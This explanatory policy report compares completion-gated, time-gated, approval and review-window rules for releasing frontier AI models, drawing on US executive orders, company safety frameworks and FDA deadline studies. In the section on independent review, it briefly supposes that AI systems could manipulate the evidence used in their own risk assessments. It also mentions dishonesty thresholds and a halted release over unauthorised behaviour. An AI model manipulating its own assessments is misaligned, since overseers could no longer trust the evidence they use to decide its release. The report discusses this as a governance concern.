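# Completion-gated and time-gated rules for releasing frontier AI models

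## What a release rule holds back, and until when

A release rule stops a developer from making a new AI model available to other people until some condition holds. Such rules concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both of 2026. AI companies began publishing release rules for themselves in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve had done so, and nine of their policies contained conditions for halting a planned deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR. Legislators and regulators have since added their own rules.

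A release rule can hold a model back until certain work is finished or until a certain time has passed. A completion rule forbids release until someone has finished a defined safety assessment. A waiting period forbids release for a fixed minimum time, regardless of what anyone finds in the meantime. Both are easily confused with two similar designs. An approval rule forbids release until someone judges the results acceptable, and a review window gives a reviewer a maximum time, after which the reviewer can no longer hold up the release. The choice among these four designs can change a model's release date by weeks.

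### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers collect and clean data, then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training they refine the model, typically alternating between training and testing until it meets their specifications. They then build a system around it (a chat interface, web access, filters against harmful requests), deploy that system, and continue to monitor and update it. In practice these stages overlap, and no particular day naturally marks the model as finished. A rule that counts days or requires a finished assessment therefore has to specify which day to use.

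During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each copy is called a checkpoint, or a "snapshot" in Anthropic's documents. Testers evaluate a particular checkpoint, and a later one may behave differently.

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model for work other than testing it, such as writing the company's software. Release means making the model available outside the developer, whether to a few selected partners or to everyone. Outsiders can see far less of internal deployment than of release, and the *International AI Safety Report* lists internal deployment among the areas where the public and policymakers know least.

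Anthropic described the whole sequence for one model in the system card, or report of the developer's tests, for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage internal systems. The company therefore arranged, for the first time, a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) before staff could use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems without human help. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested it for risks from cyberattacks, loss of control, weapons and manipulation. Anthropic then released the model to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, but not to the public.

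GPT-6 Astra went from partners to the public much faster. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days".

This report calls work that produces evidence about a model's safety "assurance activity", and three forms of it come up often. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic's capability evaluations, for instance, measure whether a model could contribute to catastrophic harms such as biological weapons. Red-teaming is a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a system, usually by attacking it as an adversary would. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) takes this definition from a 2023 US executive order. A safety case is a structured argument,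 backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes safety cases for large training runs and notes that builders and operators of nuclear power plants have to produce something similar.

### The parts of a rule

Any release rule has to specify what it blocks, which models it covers, when any time period starts, what lifts the hold, who certifies that this condition has been met, and what happens if a period ends without a decision. Drafters can get any one of these wrong independently of the others.

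Release rules usually block some form of outside access but make an exception for testing, since a rule that kept outside evaluators away from the model would also block the assessment it depends on. California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, makes this exception in its definition of "deploy", which covers giving an outside party a frontier model to use, copy, modify or build into other software, but not giving access mainly so that the outsider can help to develop or evaluate the model. Testing and use can overlap. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a small group of "alpha testers" would be the first to have the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and these testers would presumably be doing both.

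Partner access causes a similar difficulty. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of risk if it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, argues that launch partners had the model well before 7 April 2026 and that Anthropic therefore failed to publish the discussion when its policy required it. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the partners were doing with the model and whether that counts as release, so a rule that doesn't define "release" is open to the same dispute.

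California's definition of "deploy" does not cover internal deployment, although the statute separately requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. Some company rules also restrict internal use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so the company's own staff have to wait too. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in the passages that METR's comparison quotes, makes the development, marketing and use of a model depend on a finding that its risks are acceptable.

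A release rule needs a threshold for which models it covers and a way to treat new versions. California's threshold is more than 10^26 computing operations in training, including the developer's later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and other material modifications. Models that change after they have been assessed are harder to deal with. Carpenter and Ezell observe that fine-tuning and the software that developers wrap around a model can both alter its risks, so it is unclear when an altered model counts as a new one, and a regulator might know everything about the original without ever seeing the modification. The late 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework required a risk assessment for a frontier model's first external deployment, and another only for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance. This approach is sensible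 but limited, because it relies on the developer to notice those changes.

The clock start is the event that begins a waiting period or review window. It could be the end of pre-training, the first internal use, the day the developer fixes the version it means to release, or the day a reviewer receives a complete file. The choice of event can matter as much as the length of the period. Thirty days counted from the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, on 24 February, would have ended on 26 March. But staff were using an early version, and most of the evaluations in the system card concern the final snapshot. A period that starts with an early checkpoint can end before the developer has produced the version it will release.

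A hold also needs someone to certify that its condition is met. This is nearly trivial for a waiting period, since anyone who knows the start date can count the days. A completion rule needs someone to confirm that the assessors did the defined work, while an approval rule needs someone to confirm that the results are good enough, which takes different expertise and much more authority. Current company frameworks mostly keep that authority in-house. In the OpenAI framework quoted in METR's comparison, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on deployment and may accept any remaining risk.

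The last part, the default at expiry, matters only where a rule sets a maximum period. It determines whether the developer may release the model or the hold stays in place if the period ends without a decision. Drafters can settle this in one sentence.

### Four rules

Count days from the clock start, day 0. Let T be the day on which the assessment finishes and D a fixed number of days. Let J be the day on which whoever has the authority judges the results acceptable. J cannot come before T, and it may never come at all. The earliest day of release is then:

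- under a completion rule, day T;
- under a waiting period, day D;
- under an approval rule, day J;
- under a review window whose default is release, day J or day D, whichever comes first.

A 30-day waiting period sets the earliest day a developer can release a model, whereas a 30-day review window limits how long a reviewer can hold the model back, unless the rule allows an extension. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes a voluntary US arrangement with a maximum of this kind, under which agencies may have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. A drafter can also write a combined rule, which requires both a finished assessment and a minimum waiting time.

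The difference between T and J is easier to miss. A team can finish an assessment that the model fails. For example, it can complete every test on its list and report that the model gives useful help to someone building a weapon. Because the assessment is complete, a pure completion rule no longer prevents release.

One clause of California's statute comes close to a pure completion requirement. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model, but the clause sets no standard that the results must meet. Such a standard has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from the safety framework that the statute requires each large developer to write, publish and follow. The EU code combines a completion requirement with an approval requirement. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment at least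 before they place a model on the market, and they proceed only if they themselves determine that the risks are acceptable.

Carpenter and Ezell draw the same boundary from the regulator's side. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires testing before some later activity and uses the results to decide whether the activity may go ahead. Testing duties without this veto are common, and they treat them as a different instrument. The 2023 executive order, for example, only required developers to report certain test results to the government. Belfield's term "release gate regulation" covers the whole range, from a duty to share test results up to a regulator who authorises deployment. That is reasonable for a roadmap in which one is supposed to grow into the other, but readers cannot tell from the term alone whether a bad result blocks a model's release.

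A pass mark is not necessarily demanding. According to the December 2025 comparison, xAI's framework requires that, for deployment, a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal benchmark and have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test named MASK. A model that was dishonest in 45 per cent of the MASK cases would meet the dishonesty criterion.

### Three models under each rule

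Suppose that D is 30 days and that three developers each start the clock on day 0. Assessors finish testing model A on day 12 and find nothing serious. Model B is harder to test, so they need 45 days, but they also find nothing serious. They finish testing model C on day 12 and find a serious fault. The developer needs 30 more days to repair it and have the model retested. Each developer releases its model as soon as the rule allows, and whoever judges the results does so correctly and immediately.

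| Earliest day of release | Model A: clean on day 12 | Model B: clean on day 45 | Model C: serious finding on day 12, repaired and retested by day 42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completion rule | 12 | 45 | 12 |
| Waiting period | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Approval rule | 12 | 45 | 42 |
| Review window, default release | 12 | 30 | 30 |

The completion rule works well for models A and B. Model A can be released as soon as its assessment is complete, and model B is held until its longer assessment is complete. But the rule also lets model C be released on day 12 with a serious fault that its developer has just learned about. Defining the assessment to include a repair and a retest would not prevent this if the rule required only that the retest take place, because a model that failed could still be released. If the rule required the model to pass, someone would have to judge what counts as passing,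 which would make it an approval rule.

Under the waiting period, all three models are released on day 30. Model A is held for 18 days after a clean result, Model B is released with 15 days of assessment still to run, and Model C is released 12 days before its repair and retest are finished. The developer of Model C has 18 days between the finding and the release and may well use them to work on the repair, but the rule doesn't require it to. The advantage of the waiting period is that everyone knows the release date from the start and no developer can bring it forward by testing faster.

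The approval rule gives the best dates, with no idle time for A, a full assessment for B and a finished repair for C. This is partly because we assumed that the judge decides instantly and correctly. If the judge took 10 days over each file, the models would be released on days 22, 55 and 52. For drugs, Carpenter and Ezell argue that the main cost of gatekeeping comes from the experiments before the agency's decision, and only secondarily from the decision itself. If AI turns out to be similar, the assumption of an instant judge is less damaging than it looks. The assumption of a correct judge matters more. A judge who overlooked or excused the finding in model C would release it on day 12, as the completion rule does. And if a fault resists repair, an approval rule sets no limit on how long the model is held back.

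GPT-6 Astra is a rough counterpart to Model C. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own framework, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reported that it delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections, and then judged them sufficient for release. Belfield's proposal would similarly let a regulator demand more tests, safeguards or training where tests do not show acceptable safety. OpenAI's own approval rule required the delay, which a completion rule alone would not have done, and OpenAI itself decided when the delay could end.

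The review window works like an approval rule for models that are ready before day 30 and like a waiting period for the rest. Model A is released on day 12, with no idle time. Models B and C are released on day 30 because the reviewer has run out of time, and they are as unfinished as they would be under the waiting period. If the default at expiry is a continued hold, the row becomes 12, 45 and 42, the same as under the approval rule, and missing the day 30 deadline does not trigger a release.

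All of these numbers are earliest dates, and a developer can always wait longer. Anthropic, for example, chose not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and stated that its scaling policy's requirements were not the reason. A release rule matters most for developers who would not hold a model back voluntarily.

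## Review windows: the United States' 30-day rule and what happens when time runs out

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It contains the best-known time limit for frontier models, but nothing in it requires a developer to wait. People often describe the limit as a 30-day delay. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, for instance, describes companies presenting their most powerful models for voluntary review "30 days before making them publicly available".

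### What the order offers

Section 3 of the order gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners.

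The words "up to" make 30 days a maximum, so a developer that hands over its model five days before release is still within the framework. The days count back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release, and the order sets no period between the two. Engadget's version leaves out both points. Because the developer chooses the release date, it also controls how long the government has to review the model.

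Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm WilmerHale concludes from this in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government cannot veto a launch or insist on testing, and that developers keep control of the timing.

Under the order alone, the developer can therefore release the model on any day it chooses. The order sets no minimum wait, and neither the government nor the developer has to finish any test before release, so it is neither a waiting period nor a completion rule. The label "review window" only half fits, because the order limits how long a review can take but doesn't let the reviewer hold back the release. With no hold to lift, the order needs no rule for what happens when the time runs out, and it has none.

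### From 90 days to 30

The draft order in May had a longer review window. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models*, citing a readout of the draft and a second source, reported that developers would share models with the government at least 90 days before public release. The Washington lobbying firm BGR, comparing the draft with the signed order in June, wrote that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days.

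"At least 90 days" would have made any participating developer wait, whereas "up to 90 days" sets a maximum, as the signed order does. BGR's version is perhaps more reliable, because the firm was listing the differences between the two texts and mentioned a change in the number but not a change from a minimum to a maximum. But neither account quotes the clause, so it is unclear which is right.

According to BGR, some industry officials pushed to cut the 90-day review window to 14 days. Trump had planned to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The version he signed twelve days later had a 30-day window. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called this a minor win for the industry because the rest of the order had hardly changed. The 30-day figure evidently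 came from bargaining, and neither account connects 90, 14 or 30 days to the time any particular test takes.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people briefed by companies or officials. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and only if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition.

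Axios' sources also described a 30-day review during which employees would have limited access to the model, with high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it. The report doesn't specify whose employees. If the limit applies to the developer's own staff, the framework also restricts internal deployment, and taking part would burden a developer more than the order's wording suggests, since its engineers could lose much of their access to their best model for a month.

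Officials reportedly encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. This addresses one weakness of starting the clock early, because the government would be testing something very similar to the model that ships. But if testing then finds a serious problem, the developer already has a launch date and little time to fix it.

Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has asked the White House to publish the framework. Open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. Secrecy particularly weakens a time limit because people outside the process can't tell when a review began, whether it ran over, or whether the rule allowed it to.

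The administration has since added other measures. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its parts as internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, whose report is due in 120 days, around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). As the two law firms describe them at the end of October, neither measure changes the 30-day window or sets a default outcome for when it expires.

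### GPT-5.6: thirteen days without a clock

The government carried out a similar review before the framework existed. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI opened a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models, the strongest of which is Sol. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and that the government had asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. Bloomberg put the group at 20, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*.

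OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, Fortune, 2026) reported that the government had to clear each customer, with OpenAI sending names and officials giving feedback. It also reported that the list would grow the following week. On 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, OpenAI started releasing Sol to the general public, once the administration had approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026).

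It is hard to say when the 30-day period started, because neither OpenAI nor the government announced a start date. Counting from the first government preview would follow the order's terms most closely, but OpenAI's statement gives no date for it. The order's 30 days end when the developer releases a model to trusted partners, which OpenAI did on 26 June. The whole restriction, 13 days counting from that date, therefore fell in the stage after partner release, for which the order sets no maximum.

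The wait also had no end date, so nobody needed to extend it. The decision to keep waiting was formally OpenAI's, and the company described its cooperation as voluntary, but it had good reason to wait for the government. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its top models, and Anthropic took them offline. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days and suspects that developers comply because resisting would hurt them more.

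The administration's approval ended the restriction. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, called GPT-5.6 the first US frontier model cleared for release through a government access process. Under the four rules, this was an approval rule with 9 July as day J, which is roughly what section 3(c) disclaims. However, Roytburg and Nolan reported that human testers would spend two more weeks attacking the model's safeguards before launch, and two weeks from 26 June is 10 July. The end of testing and the government's approval came so close together that the dates alone can't show which one OpenAI was waiting for, although news reports credit the approval.

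OpenAI went along with the process but wrote that this kind of access should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the arrangement an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. He has a point, even though this review was short. The government made its request outside the period that the order's ceiling covers, so the ceiling did not protect OpenAI.

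### Hassabis's proposal

A few days after the GPT-5.6 release, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more formal system, also with a 30-day window. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US brokers under federal oversight. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models and test them for cyber, biological and other dangers, including signs of deception. At first, developers would voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

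The voluntary stage of Hassabis's proposal resembles the executive order. Once the tests had proved effective, however, he would adopt an approval rule requiring frontier models to pass them before deployment in the US market. His essay doesn't settle whether the 30 days would then bind the standards body, or what would happen to a model still under review on day 30. A developer can release such a model while sharing is voluntary, but once passing is compulsory, somebody has to decide whether an unfinished review keeps it off the market.

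### Release or hold at expiry

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review frontier models before release, and asks what separates a proper process from one that leaves the decision to officials' discretion. Her answer is largely procedural. The rule should set a maximum review period and let the developer release the model when that period expires. To restrict it for longer, officials should have to invoke a defined legal authority and state their grounds. She would also limit the possible outcomes to five: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under an identified legal authority. Each would need written reasons tied to published standards.

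When release is the default, an official who wants a delay must give a written reason, which a court or a congressional committee can later examine. Officials can't keep a company they dislike out of the market by ignoring its letters. Customers can also plan, because they know the latest date by which they will have an answer. US merger law has a similar default, under which companies may generally complete a deal once the statutory period ends without a challenge.

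The argument for a continued hold starts with the fact that we learn almost nothing about a model from an expired deadline. The reviewers may have been short of staff, or the model may have been unusually hard to test. The second possibility is a problem for De Mooy's argument, because the models that outlast a review are likely to include those with strange or ambiguous results. A default of release also rewards a developer for submitting its model late or answering questions slowly, whereas a default of hold gives it a reason to help the reviewers finish. A mistaken release is also harder to correct than an unnecessary hold, because a regulator can end a hold at any time but can't undo an attack that someone has already carried out with the model.

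However, if the default is to keep holding a model when the review window ends, an agency can block it indefinitely without reaching a decision. This is the clearest example of the discretion De Mooy complains about. It can also reduce safety if defenders need the model to find flaws before attackers do.

The two defaults can lead to the same release dates when the reviewer does its job. Take models A (clean on day 12), B (in testing until day 45) and C (repaired by day 42) again, with a 30-day window. Under De Mooy's scheme, a competent reviewer could clear A on day 12, order a bounded delay for B and restrict C until its repair was done. The models would then be released on days 12, 45 and 42, as they would with a default of hold. If the reviewer never answers, De Mooy's scheme releases all three on day 30, while a default of hold releases none of them.

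So the choice depends on which failure to respond in time is more likely and does more harm: an overloaded reviewer's failure on a dangerous model, or an official's needless delay on a harmless one. The easiest objection to fix is that developers gain by stalling, because stopping the clock whenever a developer's file is incomplete would remove that reward. Staffing is harder to fix. De Mooy's version also needs a legal power to extend a hold for stated reasons, which the United States has not yet enacted for this purpose. Executive Order 14409 creates no such power. Without one from some other source, a release default would allow model C onto the market on day 30, even if the reviewer had found the fault on day 12 and objected.

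### What drug deadlines did to reviewers

Drug regulation offers some evidence on how reviewers behave when time is short. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees and promised quick decisions in return. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In 2008 the FDA aimed to decide 90 per cent of new drug applications within 10 months, or within six months for priority drugs. If it misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market by default.

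In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard professor who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and his colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Severe safety problems later emerged in 14 per cent of the drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline, compared with 3 per cent of the others. The study counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

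The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of its Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter acknowledged errors and issued corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link* reported them as 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline, against 5 per cent of 226 others. He admitted leaving out "four or five" black box warnings and accused the FDA of missing many itself.

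The corrected gap is still wide, at three to one, down from nearly five to one. But the percentages represent roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, and with so few cases, four or five missing warnings make a large difference. Also, only 28 per cent of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected data count as near-deadline, far from the "vast majority" in Throckmorton's remark. The two sides must have used different definitions or records, and the size of the effect could depend on whose were right.

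In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied a richer set of approvals. They found that deadlines cause decisions to pile up just before the due date, and they again linked time pressure to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the link in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables and that the data contained clear errors. After correcting for both, they found that the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides were defending earlier positions, since Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study in the same journal.

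The pile-up seems real, since Throckmorton described much the same pattern, but its effect on safety is much less certain. Difficult applications take longer to review, so more of them will still be undecided near the deadline, and the drugs involved may be riskier whether or not reviewers rush. A null result based on so few safety problems can't rule out an effect either.

No drug in these studies was released automatically when the FDA missed a deadline, so the studies can't show what a default of release would do. They are more troubling for supporters of a default of hold. The FDA's decisions bunched up before the deadline even though missing it wouldn't have released a dangerous drug, presumably because lateness hurt the agency in other ways. A reviewer of AI models with 30 days instead of 10 months could feel the same pressure under either default, unless it can get more time simply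 by explaining in writing why it needs it.

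## What a completion rule guarantees

A completion rule sets no deadline that would rush assessors, whether their work takes ten days or ten months. If the developer obeys the rule, outsiders can be sure that someone did the listed work on the named model before its release. They can't conclude that the results were good, that the work could have found a serious fault, or that the developer released the version the assessors examined. A drafter who wants any of these assurances has to add it to the rule.

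### What a drafter has to add

The rule can give assurance about the results only if it includes a pass condition, which would have held back model C but also turns the rule into an approval rule. Developers have found such conditions hard to write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many of their thresholds use words like "severe" or "acceptable" that nobody can measure. In the study's own benchmark, once a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching level, or the developer pauses. For example, filters might have to stop 99 per cent of attempts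 to extract weapons advice once a model can answer most of an expert's questions.

The rule also has to specify who is competent to do the assessment, because otherwise a weak assessment satisfies it as well as a strong one. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous fault and that assessors never raise a false alarm. If their tests catch 90 per cent of such faults, a model with a clean result still has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the tests catch only 30 per cent, the chance is about 7 per cent, not much lower than the 10 per cent before testing.

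Drug regulators have an advantage because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, they usually know which harms to look for and have standard measurements for common ones such as liver damage. They can also easily tell that a test took place, because a company has to register a drug with the FDA before studying it in people, and hospitals and outside statisticians take part in the trials. An AI developer, by contrast, can run its evaluations entirely on its own computers. A list of tests also covers only the dangers its writers thought of, which is worrying because Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

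A competent reviewer must also be independent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by the company's own model, Claude, of its misalignment assessment. The review may well catch errors, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude can be trusted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, warns that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. The company also aims to have outsiders review its risk reports. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in the company's governance, has had the power since April 2026 to request such reviews and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

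Finally, the rule has to link the checkpoint that assessors examined to the one that the developer releases. Drug law attaches approval to a molecule, which is easy to identify. An AI developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number. Matching hashes would show that the weights are identical, but they wouldn't cover the filters and software around the model. A rule that demanded identical weights would also require a new assessment after every trivial correction to them. A more practical rule would list the changes that a developer may make without a retest and require a new assessment for everything else.

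In a footnote to its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic suggests a much looser link, in which one analysis might cover a broad category of models and each release would not need a new one. This makes sense for minor variants, but if a new model had unexpected abilities, outsiders would have a guarantee only about its category, not about the model they are using.

### Why tie release to finished work

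A completion rule is attractive because nobody has to guess in advance how long a model's assessment will take, whether 12 days for model A or 45 for model B. Models with strange results take longer to assess, and extra time is most useful for them.

But the hold adapts in this way only if the rule defines the assessment by the questions it has to answer. A fixed list of tests takes about as long on an alarming model as on a harmless one, and assessors who have run every test are finished even if a result is ambiguous. If the rule instead requires them to establish whether the model can break into a well-protected network, an ambiguous result means more work, and someone has to decide when the question is settled. So the better a completion rule adapts to hard cases, the more judgement it needs and the closer it comes to an approval rule.

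A completion rule also rewards developers for investing in assessment. A company that hires more testers, builds better tools or starts work earlier can release its model sooner, whereas under a waiting period these steps would not bring the release forward. The same incentive also gives companies a reason to keep test windows short.

Another advantage is that a pure completion rule leaves officials little discretion. The US government's action against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 shows why this might matter. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the government restricted the model after another company had found a way round its guardrails and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. He adds that the government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently, though it had similar capabilities. Officials can treat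 companies evenly more easily when they only check whether someone ran a listed test than when they judge whether a model is safe. Sexton nevertheless wants the government to judge safety, through a regular process. He has a point, because a rule that ignores test results does little to protect people whom a dangerous model might harm, even though it is fair to developers.

### How developers hold models now

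Developers rarely use pure completion rules to hold back their own models. Most of their holds depend on someone's judgement, and that person usually works for the developer.

Anthropic's policy has changed most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under a later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, the situation was acceptable if either the model's capabilities were far enough below the threshold or the company had put the required safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment. This was an approval rule that included a completion requirement, and Anthropic judged both. But if the company couldn't implement the safeguards at once, it could reduce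 the interim risk to "acceptable levels" by other means.

The version of Anthropic's policy in force since 8 July 2026 separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry standard, a developer whose model could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, for example, should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require evidence that users can't reliably get round the model's restrictions. This is an approval standard, since somebody has to decide whether an argument is strong, and the policy names third parties as the best judges. Anthropic does not commit to meeting the standard unilaterally, on the grounds that a careful developer that stops alone may leave development to careless ones. It has made further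 commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

The requirement to publish risk reports remains, and is closer to a completion rule. In these reports, the company has to explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. An outsider can check that a report exists and criticise its reasoning, but cannot stop a release by rejecting the report.

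OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, is an approval rule under which the company judges its own models. OpenAI applied something like it in September 2026, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company explained that it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI itself decided to hold the model back, as it had with GPT-6 Astra.

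Anthropic also has a hold in place, though reports describe it differently. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development. Citing the essay, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported more narrowly that Anthropic had postponed some launches because safeguards against misuse were too weak. A repost on the website Freedom Bunker (2026), the least authoritative of these sources, gives the most specific condition. It says Anthropic is holding new frontier releases until there are improvements in its misuse classifiers, which are programs that flag attempts to use a model for harm.

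If Freedom Bunker reports the condition correctly, this is an approval rule, because "improve" has no natural finishing point and none of the three reports gives a score the classifiers must reach or names an outsider who will check it. The hold also may not cover all new versions. The same repost dates the release of Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, three weeks before the essay, so the hold either began later or exempts such updates.

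In another case, Anthropic announced no condition for release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company had no plans to release an internal model called "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Because this decision doesn't depend on finishing an assessment or meeting a standard, Anthropic can reverse it at any time.

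### The Altman and Brockman statement

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed conditions for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, roughly whether people can tell what a model is doing. Because the proposal restricts when developers can move on to more capable models, it would take effect earlier than a release rule, possibly before the next model exists.

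OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

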